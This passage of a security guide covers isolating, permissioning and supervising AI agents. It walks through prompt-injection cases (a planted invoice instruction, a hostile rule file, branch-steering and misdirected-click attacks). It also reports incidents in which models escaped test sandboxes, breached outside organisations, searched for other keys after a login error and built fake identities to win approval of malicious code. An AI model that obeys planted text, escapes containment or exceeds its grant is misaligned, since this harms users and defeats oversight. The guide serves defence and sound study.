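Suppose a user runs an agent in a virtual machine on her laptop and has it process invoices from her email. One invoice contains planted text, and the agent follows it by forwarding a client's bank statements to a stranger. The virtual machine works as designed and protects her laptop, but it does not stop the leak, because the statements are on the mail provider's servers and the provider receives a normal request from a signed-in user. Deleting the virtual machine afterwards does not get the statements back.

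Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* also says that isolation "doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access you've granted". Isolation could not have protected Summer Yue's inbox either, because OpenClaw would have had the same permission to delete her mail wherever it ran.

The bookkeeper would gain more by forwarding only the invoices to a second mailbox for the agent. The agent could then leak the invoices but not the bank statements. Isolating the computer protects what is on it, but access to an online account has to be limited separately.

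### Desktop control outside the sandbox

In the main products that combine shell commands with desktop control, the sandbox contains only part of what the agent does, although product descriptions can give the impression that it contains everything.

| Product | Where shell commands run | Where desktop control runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | In an operating-system sandbox, if the user turns it on | On the user's actual desktop, with permission for each application |
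| Claude Cowork | In a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, or in a local virtual machine for some existing desktop installations | On the user's actual desktop, with permission for each application |
| OpenAI Codex | In an operating-system sandbox by default | On the user's actual desktop, with permission for each application |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | In a restricted process or a separate session | Not in the first release of separate sessions, which have no interactive desktop |

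The limits on a request therefore depend on how the agent carries it out. If Codex tries to change a file outside its workspace with a shell command, the sandbox blocks the change or the user has to approve it. If Codex makes the same change by clicking in an application that the user has allowed, the workspace boundary doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns that desktop control can affect applications and system settings outside the project. If the agent uses the person's browser, websites may treat its clicks as the account holder's.

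OpenAI offers desktop control on macOS and Windows, but it does not let Codex operate terminal programs or Codex itself through the screen, because doing so could bypass its security policies. Many code editors have a built-in terminal, though, so users should be careful about approving them.

In Cowork installations that still run sessions locally, shell commands run in a virtual machine, but the part of Cowork that reads files and fetches web pages runs directly on the computer. Application permissions, rather than the virtual machine, restrict that part. Anthropic doesn't currently offer desktop control on its Team and Enterprise plans, so those customers avoid the widest gap in isolation.

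To isolate an agent that controls the desktop, the owner has to isolate the whole desktop by installing the agent and the applications it will use in a virtual machine, on a remote machine or on a spare computer. The agent can click on anything there, so the owner should install only what the task needs.

### Where stolen data can go

An agent confined to one folder can still leak everything in that folder. Suppose a firm lets an agent work only on a project that contains source code and a key for its payment service. A planted instruction tells the agent to send the key to an outside server. File isolation keeps the rest of the computer out of reach, but the agent needs to read the project to do its job. Only a limit on where the agent can send data, called egress control, can stop the transfer. A key is short enough to fit into a single web address, so watching for large uploads wouldn't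 catch the leak.

Restricting only the network is also weak, because an agent with free use of the file system can alter a program or startup file that later runs outside the sandbox, where the network limit doesn't apply. Anthropic therefore tells users of Claude Code that they need both file system and network isolation.

Egress control usually uses a proxy, a program that all network traffic has to pass through. The proxy compares each requested domain with an approved list. By default, Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it can approve a connection to github.com but cannot inspect what the agent sends there.

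A proxy that checks only the domain can't prevent data theft through the many useful sites that accept material from anyone. An attacker with a GitHub account can have the agent upload stolen code to a project the attacker owns, and the proxy will allow it if GitHub is a permitted domain. Removing the firm's GitHub password from the sandbox doesn't fully solve this, since the planted text can include a password for the attacker's account. Anthropic warns that approving broad domains such as github.com can open a route for stolen data, and that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise which site it is contacting. For users who need a stronger guarantee, it suggests a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

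A firm can often avoid the problem by approving a more limited destination. If the agent needs software packages, an administrator can copy the approved ones to an internal server that allows only downloads. The agent can then install what it needs without contacting any public site that accepts uploads.

Some traffic doesn't go through the sandbox's proxy. The list of approved domains for Claude Code's shell commands has no effect on its separate web-fetching tool. In Cowork's cloud sessions, Anthropic's servers make the calls to connected services such as email, and the credentials for those services never enter the sandbox. This protects the credentials from theft, but the agent can presumably still send email through a connector even if an administrator gives the sandbox no network access.

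The sandbox also has to allow traffic to the model's provider. Anthropic notes that even with a sandbox, prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or to the provider the customer has configured. A firm that is not allowed to share a document with the provider has to keep it out of the agent's reach.

### Setting up the limits

A small firm might want a coding agent to write a program that converts its suppliers' price lists. The agent would need the program's code, a few sample lists and some public software packages, but not client records or anybody's email.

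1. **Limit the files.** Copy the code and samples into a new folder and allow writing only there. Then restrict reading as well. Claude Code has a setting, permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories, that closes the home directory to sandboxed commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains how to make chosen files unreadable in Codex. Keep the agent's own configuration files read-only even inside the folder, because an agent that can edit them may be able to plant a command that runs outside the sandbox later. NVIDIA advises that only a person editing these files by hand should be able to change them, with no option to approve a change by the agent.

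2. **Put every process inside the boundary.** Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but not its file tools, local connectors to other software, or hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. To cover these too, run the whole of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime that encloses the entire program, but it is still a beta preview. Don't give the agent access to the channel that controls Docker, a common container system, since this effectively gives it access to the host machine.

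3. **Start with no network and add destinations one at a time.** The firm here may need only its internal package server. In Codex, turning on network access for commands without also turning on the network_proxy feature allows unrestricted outbound connections. In Claude Code, the strictAllowlist setting refuses unlisted domains for shell commands instead of asking the user about them. Private addresses should stay closed, apart from that one server, so that the agent cannot explore the office network.

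4. **Start with no credentials.** Add only those that the task needs, preferably ones that expire within hours. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the user has to name each one. It can also give a command a meaningless placeholder and have the proxy insert the real password when the command contacts an approved site. On macOS, this works for passwords in environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start) but not for those in files, which it blocks instead.

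5. **Save a clean snapshot before the agent starts.** A snapshot is a copy of the machine's state that the owner can return to. Store it where the agent cannot reach it. Delete and rebuild the environment regularly, because old credentials, code and downloaded files accumulate there. NVIDIA gives weekly rebuilding of virtual machines as an example.

6. **Test each limit before giving the agent real data.**

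A snapshot restores only the machine, not online accounts. A snapshot taken after an attack also preserves whatever the attacker planted. For code, the owner can also restore earlier versions from a version-control system. OpenAI recommends saving versions often. In its default mode, Codex keeps the project's version history read-only, so an agent that damages the current files cannot easily damage their history.

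Claude Code has two fallbacks that can run commands outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, depending on the user's permissions, and an existing rule that allows the command can approve the retry without a prompt. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true and `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off both fallbacks. Administrators can impose these settings on every developer, which is safer than relying on each person to remember them.

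Tight settings interrupt some work. Docker commands don't run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from it, even to an approved address. Users can exempt particular commands, but an exempt command runs with the user's full access. If the firm adds many exemptions, it should move the whole project into a container or virtual machine, where those programs work normally.

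### Testing that the limits hold

The tests should try to break each rule using harmless material. For the firm with the price lists, they could look like this:

| Test | Result if the limit works |
|---|---|
| Read a marker file outside the project, once with a shell command and once with the agent's file tool | Both attempts fail |
| Create a file in the user's home directory | An error, and no new file |
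| Change the agent's configuration | An error, and no change |
| Contact an unlisted web server that the firm controls | An error, and nothing in the server's log |
| Upload a made-up price list to an unapproved account on an approved site | An error; a successful upload shows that the route is open |
| Print the environment variables | No real password or key appears |
| Start the agent with a required part of the sandbox missing | The agent refuses to start |
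| Restore the snapshot | The clean project opens and works |

The error has to come from the operating system or the proxy. If the model declines to run the command, the tester has learned nothing about the sandbox. OpenAI's "codex sandbox" command runs any other command under Codex's restrictions, so the tester can run the test without the model. In Claude Code, the tester should ask Claude to run the command, because commands that a person types directly usually run outside the sandbox.

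Each tool needs its own test because different tools follow different rules. A shell command may fail to read the marker file while the file tool can open it. Web access also needs separate tests through a shell command, the fetching tool, a connector and the browser.

A program can start normally without its settings being in force. Anthropic warns that its sandbox runtime will start even if the user's settings file doesn't exist. The built-in rules that then apply are strict, but a misspelled setting elsewhere could allow access the user meant to block. Claude Code also skips masking a credential file if its search pattern finds nothing to hide, which leaves the real file readable.

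Updates can change what a setting does. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn the retry outside the sandbox back on after the user had disabled it. An administrator who tested the older version with an ordinary project might have missed this, because only a project with the opposite setting would expose it. Repeating the tests after each update takes little time once someone has written them down.

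Passing every test shows only that the routes the firm thought of are closed. Others may exist, so the choice of boundary still matters.

### When isolation failed in 2026

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several cases from July and August in which agents went beyond what their testers had intended:

- **OpenAI and Hugging Face.** During a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated sandbox, OpenAI's models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.
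- **Anthropic and three organisations.** In cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three outside organisations, and one of the intrusions went undetected for months.
- **The UK AI Security Institute.** During cyber testing by the institute, a government body that examines advanced models, an Anthropic model created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.

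Isolation failed in OpenAI's case. In Anthropic's case, the setup was at least partly at fault, since *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes the evaluations as misconfigured. All of these agents exceeded their tasks without an outside attacker misleading them.

Such behaviour should be rarer in ordinary use than in these tests. The tasks called for hacking skills, whereas an agent reconciling invoices has no obvious reason to look for weaknesses in its sandbox. Evaluators also often switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure its full capability, while customers normally get the product with its filters on. Laboratories also run many tests, which brings out rare behaviour. A list of incidents without the number of runs behind it cannot provide a failure rate, so these cases are not a sound basis for estimating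 how often an office agent will break out.

They are better evidence about the boundaries themselves, because specialists at well-funded laboratories built these environments to contain capable models, and the environments still failed or left openings. A small firm is unlikely to configure its systems more carefully. A model's safeguards don't correct a wrong network setting, and filters for planted instructions or harmful requests may not catch an agent that pursues a legitimate goal too far. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing-technology company Starkey, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it.

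Tests with safeguards off also show early what later products could do. Microsoft's stated reasons for adding small virtual machines to MXC include research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. TechTarget reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left its test sandbox to look up answers, and anyone can already download that model and run it without added filters.

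An operating-system sandbox that allows connections to only a short list of destinations is still a reasonable choice for a programmer who watches a coding agent work on public code. An agent that runs unattended or handles code from strangers should have a virtual machine with no route to the internal network. If the firm also gives the agent hacking tools, it should cut the agent's internet connection completely, on the assumption that the agent will try whatever it can reach. The intrusion that went unnoticed for months is a reason to keep network logs outside the agent's environment and have somebody read them, since people can't limit the damage from a breach they don't know about.

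## Setting permissions and approvals

Once isolation has limited which systems an agent can reach, permissions limit what it may do with them. For example, only the account's permissions determine whether the agent can read one folder in the bookkeeper's mailbox, read everything or also send mail.

Users often loosen permissions that become a nuisance, so it matters who can change them. Soldani notes that company-managed settings are the only layer of control that an individual Claude Code user cannot turn off.

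### Ways to limit what an agent may do

The simplest choice is between read and write access. An agent that compares invoices with purchase orders only needs to read them. Read-only access prevents it from altering the records, though it could still leak them. A person should set the level of access, because an agent may choose badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automatic check stopped it.

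A list of allowed sites, applications or commands works only if each entry is narrow. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly safer, because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. A rule that allows one named test script would avoid many of the same interruptions.

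An agent that uses its owner's login has all of the owner's access, and it may be unclear from the logs which of them did what. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can give it fewer rights and shut it off without locking out the owner. But Microsoft's documentation describes the access of an agent with its own identity as persistent and accumulative, whereas access on a user's behalf lasts only for the request. Colleagues may share documents with the agent until it can read far more than its job requires, so somebody has to review the account's access regularly.

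Short-lived credentials limit what an agent can do with a password or key it comes across. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other keys, with no attacker involved. Any expired keys it found would have been useless. Expiry gives little protection during the task, because even an hour is long enough to copy a mailbox.

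A credential can also be limited to one purpose. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the agent never holds the user's GitHub credential. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it holds a limited one that works only with a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is uploading code only to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within a project), and then adds the user's credential.

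Spending limits should cap the total as well as each payment. An agent with a £500 limit per payment and no overall limit can spend £10,000 in twenty payments. A prepaid card with £500 on it is safer, although it won't stop the agent from agreeing to a contract for which the supplier sends an invoice later.

Where possible, the service the agent is using should enforce the limit. If a bank requires a second person to approve every new payee, the requirement applies whether the agent uses a connector, a browser or the desktop. Many sandbox settings cover only one of those routes. But the user depends on what each service offers, and many consumer websites offer only a single login with full rights.

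### An agent that books travel

Suppose an employee in London wants an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon and three hotel nights for at most £900. The quickest and probably most common way to start is to run the agent in her own browser and connect it to her email and calendar. The table compares the access this gives the agent with what the job requires.

| Part of the job | Access it needs | Access it usually gets | What the difference allows |
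|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing dates | None, if she supplies them | Reading and changing her whole calendar | Leaking client names and medical appointments; deleting meetings |
| Comparing prices | Public travel sites | A browser signed in to all her accounts | Acting in her bank, work and social media accounts |
| Naming the traveller | Her name, date of birth and any passport details the airline requires | A travel account with her family's details and past bookings | Leaking other people's passport numbers; cancelling other trips |
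| Paying | A card with £900 on it | A saved credit card | Spending up to the credit limit |
| Getting the confirmation | None, because the airline emails her | Reading and sending all her mail | Theft of messages, account takeover, false messages in her name |

The job doesn't require access to her mailbox or calendar. She can type in the dates and read the confirmation herself, which takes a minute or two and removes the most serious harms in the table. For the rest, she can use a remote browser, a new travel account containing only her own details, and a virtual card with a fixed spending limit, which many banks offer.

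Even then, the agent could lose the £900. A hostile hotel listing could send it to a fraudulent site, which would also get her passport details. The agent could also misread a date and buy a non-refundable ticket she can't use, or add travel insurance she didn't ask for. These limits would not block a bad booking that costs the same as a good one, so she should approve the payment herself. Meta's Rule of Two would also require supervision here.

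### How well people review an agent's requests

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in a hundred were for a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic approver, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

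The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue evidently matters, but even early in a session they approved about five in six dangerous commands. Showing people fewer prompts is therefore unlikely to be enough unless the remaining prompts also make the danger easier to see.

Anthropic sponsored the study and has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers auto mode as the alternative to manual review. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer on a real project. But even if they had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have missed more than half.

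Adding the testers' review to auto mode would not have helped much either. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. An organisation that counts an automatic check and routine human approval as two independent safeguards is probably overestimating its protection.

People seem to pay more attention to plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people read plans that describe the work in terms they care about.

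### What auto mode misses

Since August 14, 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator chose another mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

In auto mode, as Anthropic first described it, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A classifier reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. A misled agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

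Anthropic tested this design on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% by mistake |
| Artificial attempts to steal data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |

The 17% figure corresponds to nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request for Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

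Auto mode may have done better in the controlled study because the commands there were clearly dangerous. An action that goes too far often resembles the one the user requested, so the 17% is more relevant to that risk than the 89% in Anthropic's announcement. Machine Heart, in *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because file edits bypassed the classifier.

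Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks before the changes and 7% after. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement was probably not limited to familiar examples.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, and some may have used manual approval for riskier work.

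A third test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, covered prompt injection. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer and 19.03% of the time with full access. The test is better evidence of the effect of Codex's reviewer than of auto mode, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks off.

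Auto mode is a good replacement for routinely clicking through approvals, but it misses too often to be relied on for actions that could cause permanent damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends using the mode in isolated environments.

### Choosing the few actions that need approval

When a task requires spending money, sending information outside the organisation or doing something that can't be undone, the agent should need a person's approval first. Software should block any action the task never requires, so that nobody can approve it by accident. Reversible work inside the agreed limits can go ahead without approval. For the Lisbon trip, the agent can compare fares freely, must ask before paying, and should be unable to open the mailbox.

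The default rules in auto mode are a useful checklist for coding agents. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (for example, by switching off logs), using code or credentials the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

Sandboxing removes many of the remaining prompts because the agent can work freely inside the sandbox. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut prompts by 84%, but this figure doesn't measure whether people reviewed the rest more carefully.

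Each approval prompt should describe the action's effect, since the command alone can be misleading. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's system gives the approver a short report of what the command changes, and in both cases the report contained enough evidence to block the command. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record of the command's activity. The approver in the paper was automated, but a person would probably benefit at least as much from not having to read the raw record.

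For the flight, a prompt that says "Allow the agent to click Continue?" is nearly useless. A better one would say: "Pay £412 to the airline for one adult, London to Lisbon, 4 March, returning 7 March. No refunds. You asked for 4 to 7 March and a total of no more than £900." Showing the requested and actual dates together makes a wrong date easy to spot. If the agent is sending a file, the prompt should show the recipient and let the user open the file.

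Software should fill in these details from the actual transaction, because a misled agent could describe a bad payment as a good one. The approval should lapse if the price, recipient or contents change. If the agent controls the desktop, the request should go to another device, such as the user's phone, because the agent might otherwise be able to click the approval button itself.

An organisation can test its approval process by occasionally inserting a harmless request that staff should refuse, much as Anthropic did. If most staff approve it, the organisation should stop counting approval as a control for that action.

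### Testing which permissions a task needs

In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a coding agent needs the permissions a project requests. Coding agents often read instruction files, known as rules, that explain how to work on a project. An attacker who can edit a rule file can add a request unrelated to the task, such as uploading an archive to an outside server.

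Aletheia tests a rule file in four steps:

1. A language model translates the file's requests into separate permissions. The upload request becomes permission to read the archive, permission to run the transfer program and permission to connect to the server.
2. The agent does a coding task in a sandbox with all the requested permissions.
3. The agent repeats the task from the same starting point with one permission removed. It still reads the full rule file, including the upload request. Aletheia does this once for each permission, restoring the others each time.
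4. The same tests check the code from every run. If the code passes both with and without a permission, the task didn't need it, and Aletheia flags the rule file as suspicious.

Aletheia flagged all 314 rule files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Testing a harmless file took 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. A file with three permissions requires four runs, so files with more permissions tend to cost more to test.

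These results come from one model, GPT-5.5, and one small task, renaming a function without changing what it does. That task needs almost no outside access, so nearly anything an attacker requests will look unnecessary. Detection would probably be harder in a task that needs the network. A legitimate rule about publishing software could also look suspicious during a renaming task, so a flag doesn't prove malice.

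The method also doesn't find the smallest workable set of permissions. An agent with two editing tools may need only one of them, and it doesn't matter which. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for another reason.

An organisation can still use the idea by hand. The traveller could remove the agent's calendar access and see whether it can prepare a booking up to the point of payment, then restore the calendar and try without the mailbox. If both attempts work, she should try once without either. She should also test less common jobs, such as changing a booking, before she removes anything permanently.

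### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

Microsoft announced a system called Dynamic Permissions in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) explains that the system gives an agent its own identity and only the permissions an approved task needs, then withdraws them when the task no longer needs them. The agent can't get permissions that its user lacks, and actions with a larger impact can require a person's approval. In an example from Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, an agent that analyses accounting documents starts with no standing permissions instead of inheriting all of the employee's.

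A companion feature, Dynamic Conditional Access, can reduce an agent's permissions during a task if its behaviour starts to look risky. Suppose an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated. The system could remove its permission to approve expenses but let it continue reviewing them. If the risk rose further, the system could isolate or stop the agent.

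Limits set before a task are more dependable than reducing access during it, because they work even if nobody notices an attack. Reducing access during the task depends on detecting the problem in time, and it can't bring back a file the agent has already sent. However, the initial limits depend on judging correctly what the task needs. A finance director's agent could receive dangerously broad access because the director has it.

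In November, *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) described the controls in Dynamic Permissions, which was then in preview. They include separation-of-duties rules, which generally prevent one account from, for example, both submitting and approving a payment. Help Net Security reports no test results for the system, so a company should test it with harmless attacks before relying on it. A small firm can get some of the same protection now by giving the agent a separate account and setting its access to expire.

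### Whether tight permissions defeat the purpose

Tight permissions suit repeated tasks better than occasional ones because they take time to set up. Someone who needs a single flight would often find it easier to book it herself than to arrange a virtual card, a new travel account and a remote browser for an agent. If the setup takes 30 minutes and the agent then saves 15 minutes per booking, she breaks even on the second trip and saves time from the third onwards.

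The objection applies more strongly to constant prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An organisation that interrupts its staff just as often should expect them to look for a way around the prompts too.

A spending cap or a read-only account, by contrast, doesn't interrupt the user until the agent reaches the limit. The 84% drop in permission prompts with sandboxing also suggests that firm limits can make an agent more convenient, because the user doesn't have to approve each step within them.

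Some agents are useful mainly because they have broad access. A personal assistant that can find and answer any message from the past ten years loses much of its value if it can read only one folder. Its owner could limit it to reading and drafting, without sending or browsing, as with the consultant's mail agent. It could still search every message, but would save less time on replies. If drafts alone don't save enough time to justify the agent, the remaining benefit comes from letting it send private information without review, and that convenience is not worth the risk for confidential records.

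## Agent designs that limit what web content can change

A mail agent that can only read and draft messages is fairly safe because it can do very little. Some researchers want agents to keep more of their abilities and instead limit how a stranger's text can affect the way agents use them. They assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, so they design the agent to leave a successful attacker with little they can do.

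The central idea is to plan before reading. A model that has seen only the user's request writes the steps of the task. The agent then reads emails and web pages to fill in details such as a price or a date. Nothing it reads can add a step, so a hostile hotel listing could still give a false price but could not make the agent search a mailbox when the plan has no step for that.

Willison proposed a version of this in 2023 with two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues built on this split in a system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

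### CaMeL on one task

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent: "Send the March accounts to the address in Priya's last email." Priya's email quotes a supplier's message in which an attacker has planted text. The text orders the agent to forward the shop's bank statements and gives a false address for the accounts. With the parts that *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper on CaMeL, describes, the task would go like this:

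1. The privileged model receives the owner's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find Priya's last email, extract an address from it, fetch the March accounts, and send them to the address.
2. The interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program and makes every tool call, fetches the email. It tags the email with its source and with the people who may read it.
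3. The quarantined model reads the email to extract the address. It has no tools, so it can't forward the bank statements. But the planted text may fool it into returning the false address, which the interpreter stores with a tag showing that it came from the email.
4. The interpreter fetches the accounts. Their tag lists the owner and her accountant as permitted readers.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the request, its contents and their tags to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". The false address doesn't belong to a permitted reader, so the policy denies the request.

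The fixed plan blocks the order to forward bank statements but not the false address, because the program is supposed to send the accounts to an address from the email. CaMeL therefore needs the tags as well. A sandbox wouldn't help either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email, an injected prompt can make it send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

The tags can also block legitimate actions. If Priya's real address isn't on the list of permitted readers, the policy blocks it too. The usual solution is to ask the user, which brings back the approval prompts that people tend to click through.

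*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's published results. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

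CaMeL doesn't try to prevent misleading text, so a poisoned document can still produce a false summary. Its creators also found ways to leak information without breaking any policy. In one, the attacker triggers an error, and the program's reaction reveals information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, partly because Python's error handling makes such leaks hard to rule out.

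### Why computer use is harder

AgentDojo's agents use tools with clear meanings. A request to send an email names the recipient, so a policy can check who will receive it. A computer-using agent asks to click at a point on the screen, and the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point. The planner can't know where a button is without looking at the screen, and the screen may contain the attacker's text.

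*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a planner that never sees the screen. The planner writes one complete plan at the start, with a branch for every situation it predicts. For example, one branch closes a cookie banner if one appears, and another opens the browser if it isn't open. While the plan runs, a quarantined model checks the screen to answer narrow questions such as "Is a cookie banner visible?" The interpreter uses each answer to choose a branch.

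These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps never run. In return, the design guarantees what Foerster and colleagues call control flow integrity, which means that the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions.

The design loses more usefulness than the headline result suggests. Foerster and colleagues report that it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. The unprotected agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, had solved 109 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically. The protected agent solved 62 of them within five attempts each, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt result is more relevant to real accounts, because an agent that emails the wrong person can't undo it and try again.

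The same caution applies to the reported 19% improvement for a small open model. The model scored 29.0% with protection and 24.4% without, but the protected version had three attempts. With one, it would have scored about 22%.

### What content can still change

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan can still fake what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call one form of this attack "branch steering". Many plans include a step that closes cookie banners, so an advertisement can imitate a banner. The quarantined model returns the fake banner's location, the interpreter clicks on it, and the agent lands on the attacker's site while still following its plan. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but their attacks got past both checks.

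*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the same system that doesn't depend on the choice of branch. The task was to upvote a particular forum post, and planted content made the quarantined model return the position of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs. The plan had fixed the instruction to click the upvote button, but the quarantined model chose where on the screen to click after reading the attacker's content.

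Damage is therefore less limited for computer use than for an agent with named tools, because a misdirected click can trigger anything clickable on that page. Serious attacks should still be harder than with an ordinary agent, because an attacker may need several false answers that fit together. Foerster and colleagues expect a plan for transferring money to be much harder to steer than a routine for closing banners.

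### Deciding which parts of the screen to trust

Newer designs let the planner see the screen after software has hidden any parts that strangers may have written. The agent can then choose each action as it goes, which makes it much more useful, but its security depends on correctly labelling which parts to hide.

Secure-CUA, whose creators include researchers at Google, uses rules that people write by hand for each website. On a shopping site, for example, the rules mark the shop's own buttons and field labels as trusted and reviews and advertisements as untrusted. A browser extension covers the untrusted parts with placeholders. The model that chooses the action and the model that finds the button both receive only the covered version, so planted content like that in the downvote attack never reaches them. A company could write such rules for the few systems its staff use every day, but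 nobody could write them by hand for the whole web.

SA-CUA, the system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), starts with the whole page hidden and reveals only the parts that a rule marks as trusted. A language model writes the rules for each type of page from an accessibility tree with the text removed, so it can see that a page has a list of comments but not what they contain. The model then checks some of its rules against the real text, but this check can only withdraw trust.

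On 160 hand-labelled screens, the rules revealed no free text that an outsider could have written, though by the rule of three this result is consistent with leaks on almost 2% of screens. They also hid 62% or 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules. An earlier method, which starts with everything visible and hides untrusted parts, failed to hide 37% to 44% of outsiders' free text on web pages when the same models did the labelling.

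*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) limits which controls the agent can use. For every button, link and form field, a model determines whether the user's task requires it. The model's input contains only the task, the control itself and the chain of page elements that contain it. If the task is to order a bow tie, a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence whether the "reset password" button is enabled, because the review isn't part of the model's input for that button.

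The chain itself sometimes contains a stranger's text, so Prismata also reads each chain from the outside inwards and looks for signs such as a "Reviews" heading. It makes everything beneath such a heading read-only, or hides it if the task doesn't need it. Ordinary software then blocks any click that the labels don't permit.

Villa and colleagues sampled 90,408 places where pages held untrusted content and found that 94 (0.1%) contained a control without an earlier warning sign. Language models labelled the sample, so labelling errors could change the figure.

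Some other defences set limits for whole websites, for instance by making a domain read-only. This is simpler, but too coarse for a shopping site, where reviews and the "buy" button share a domain.

### Letting an untrusted value through

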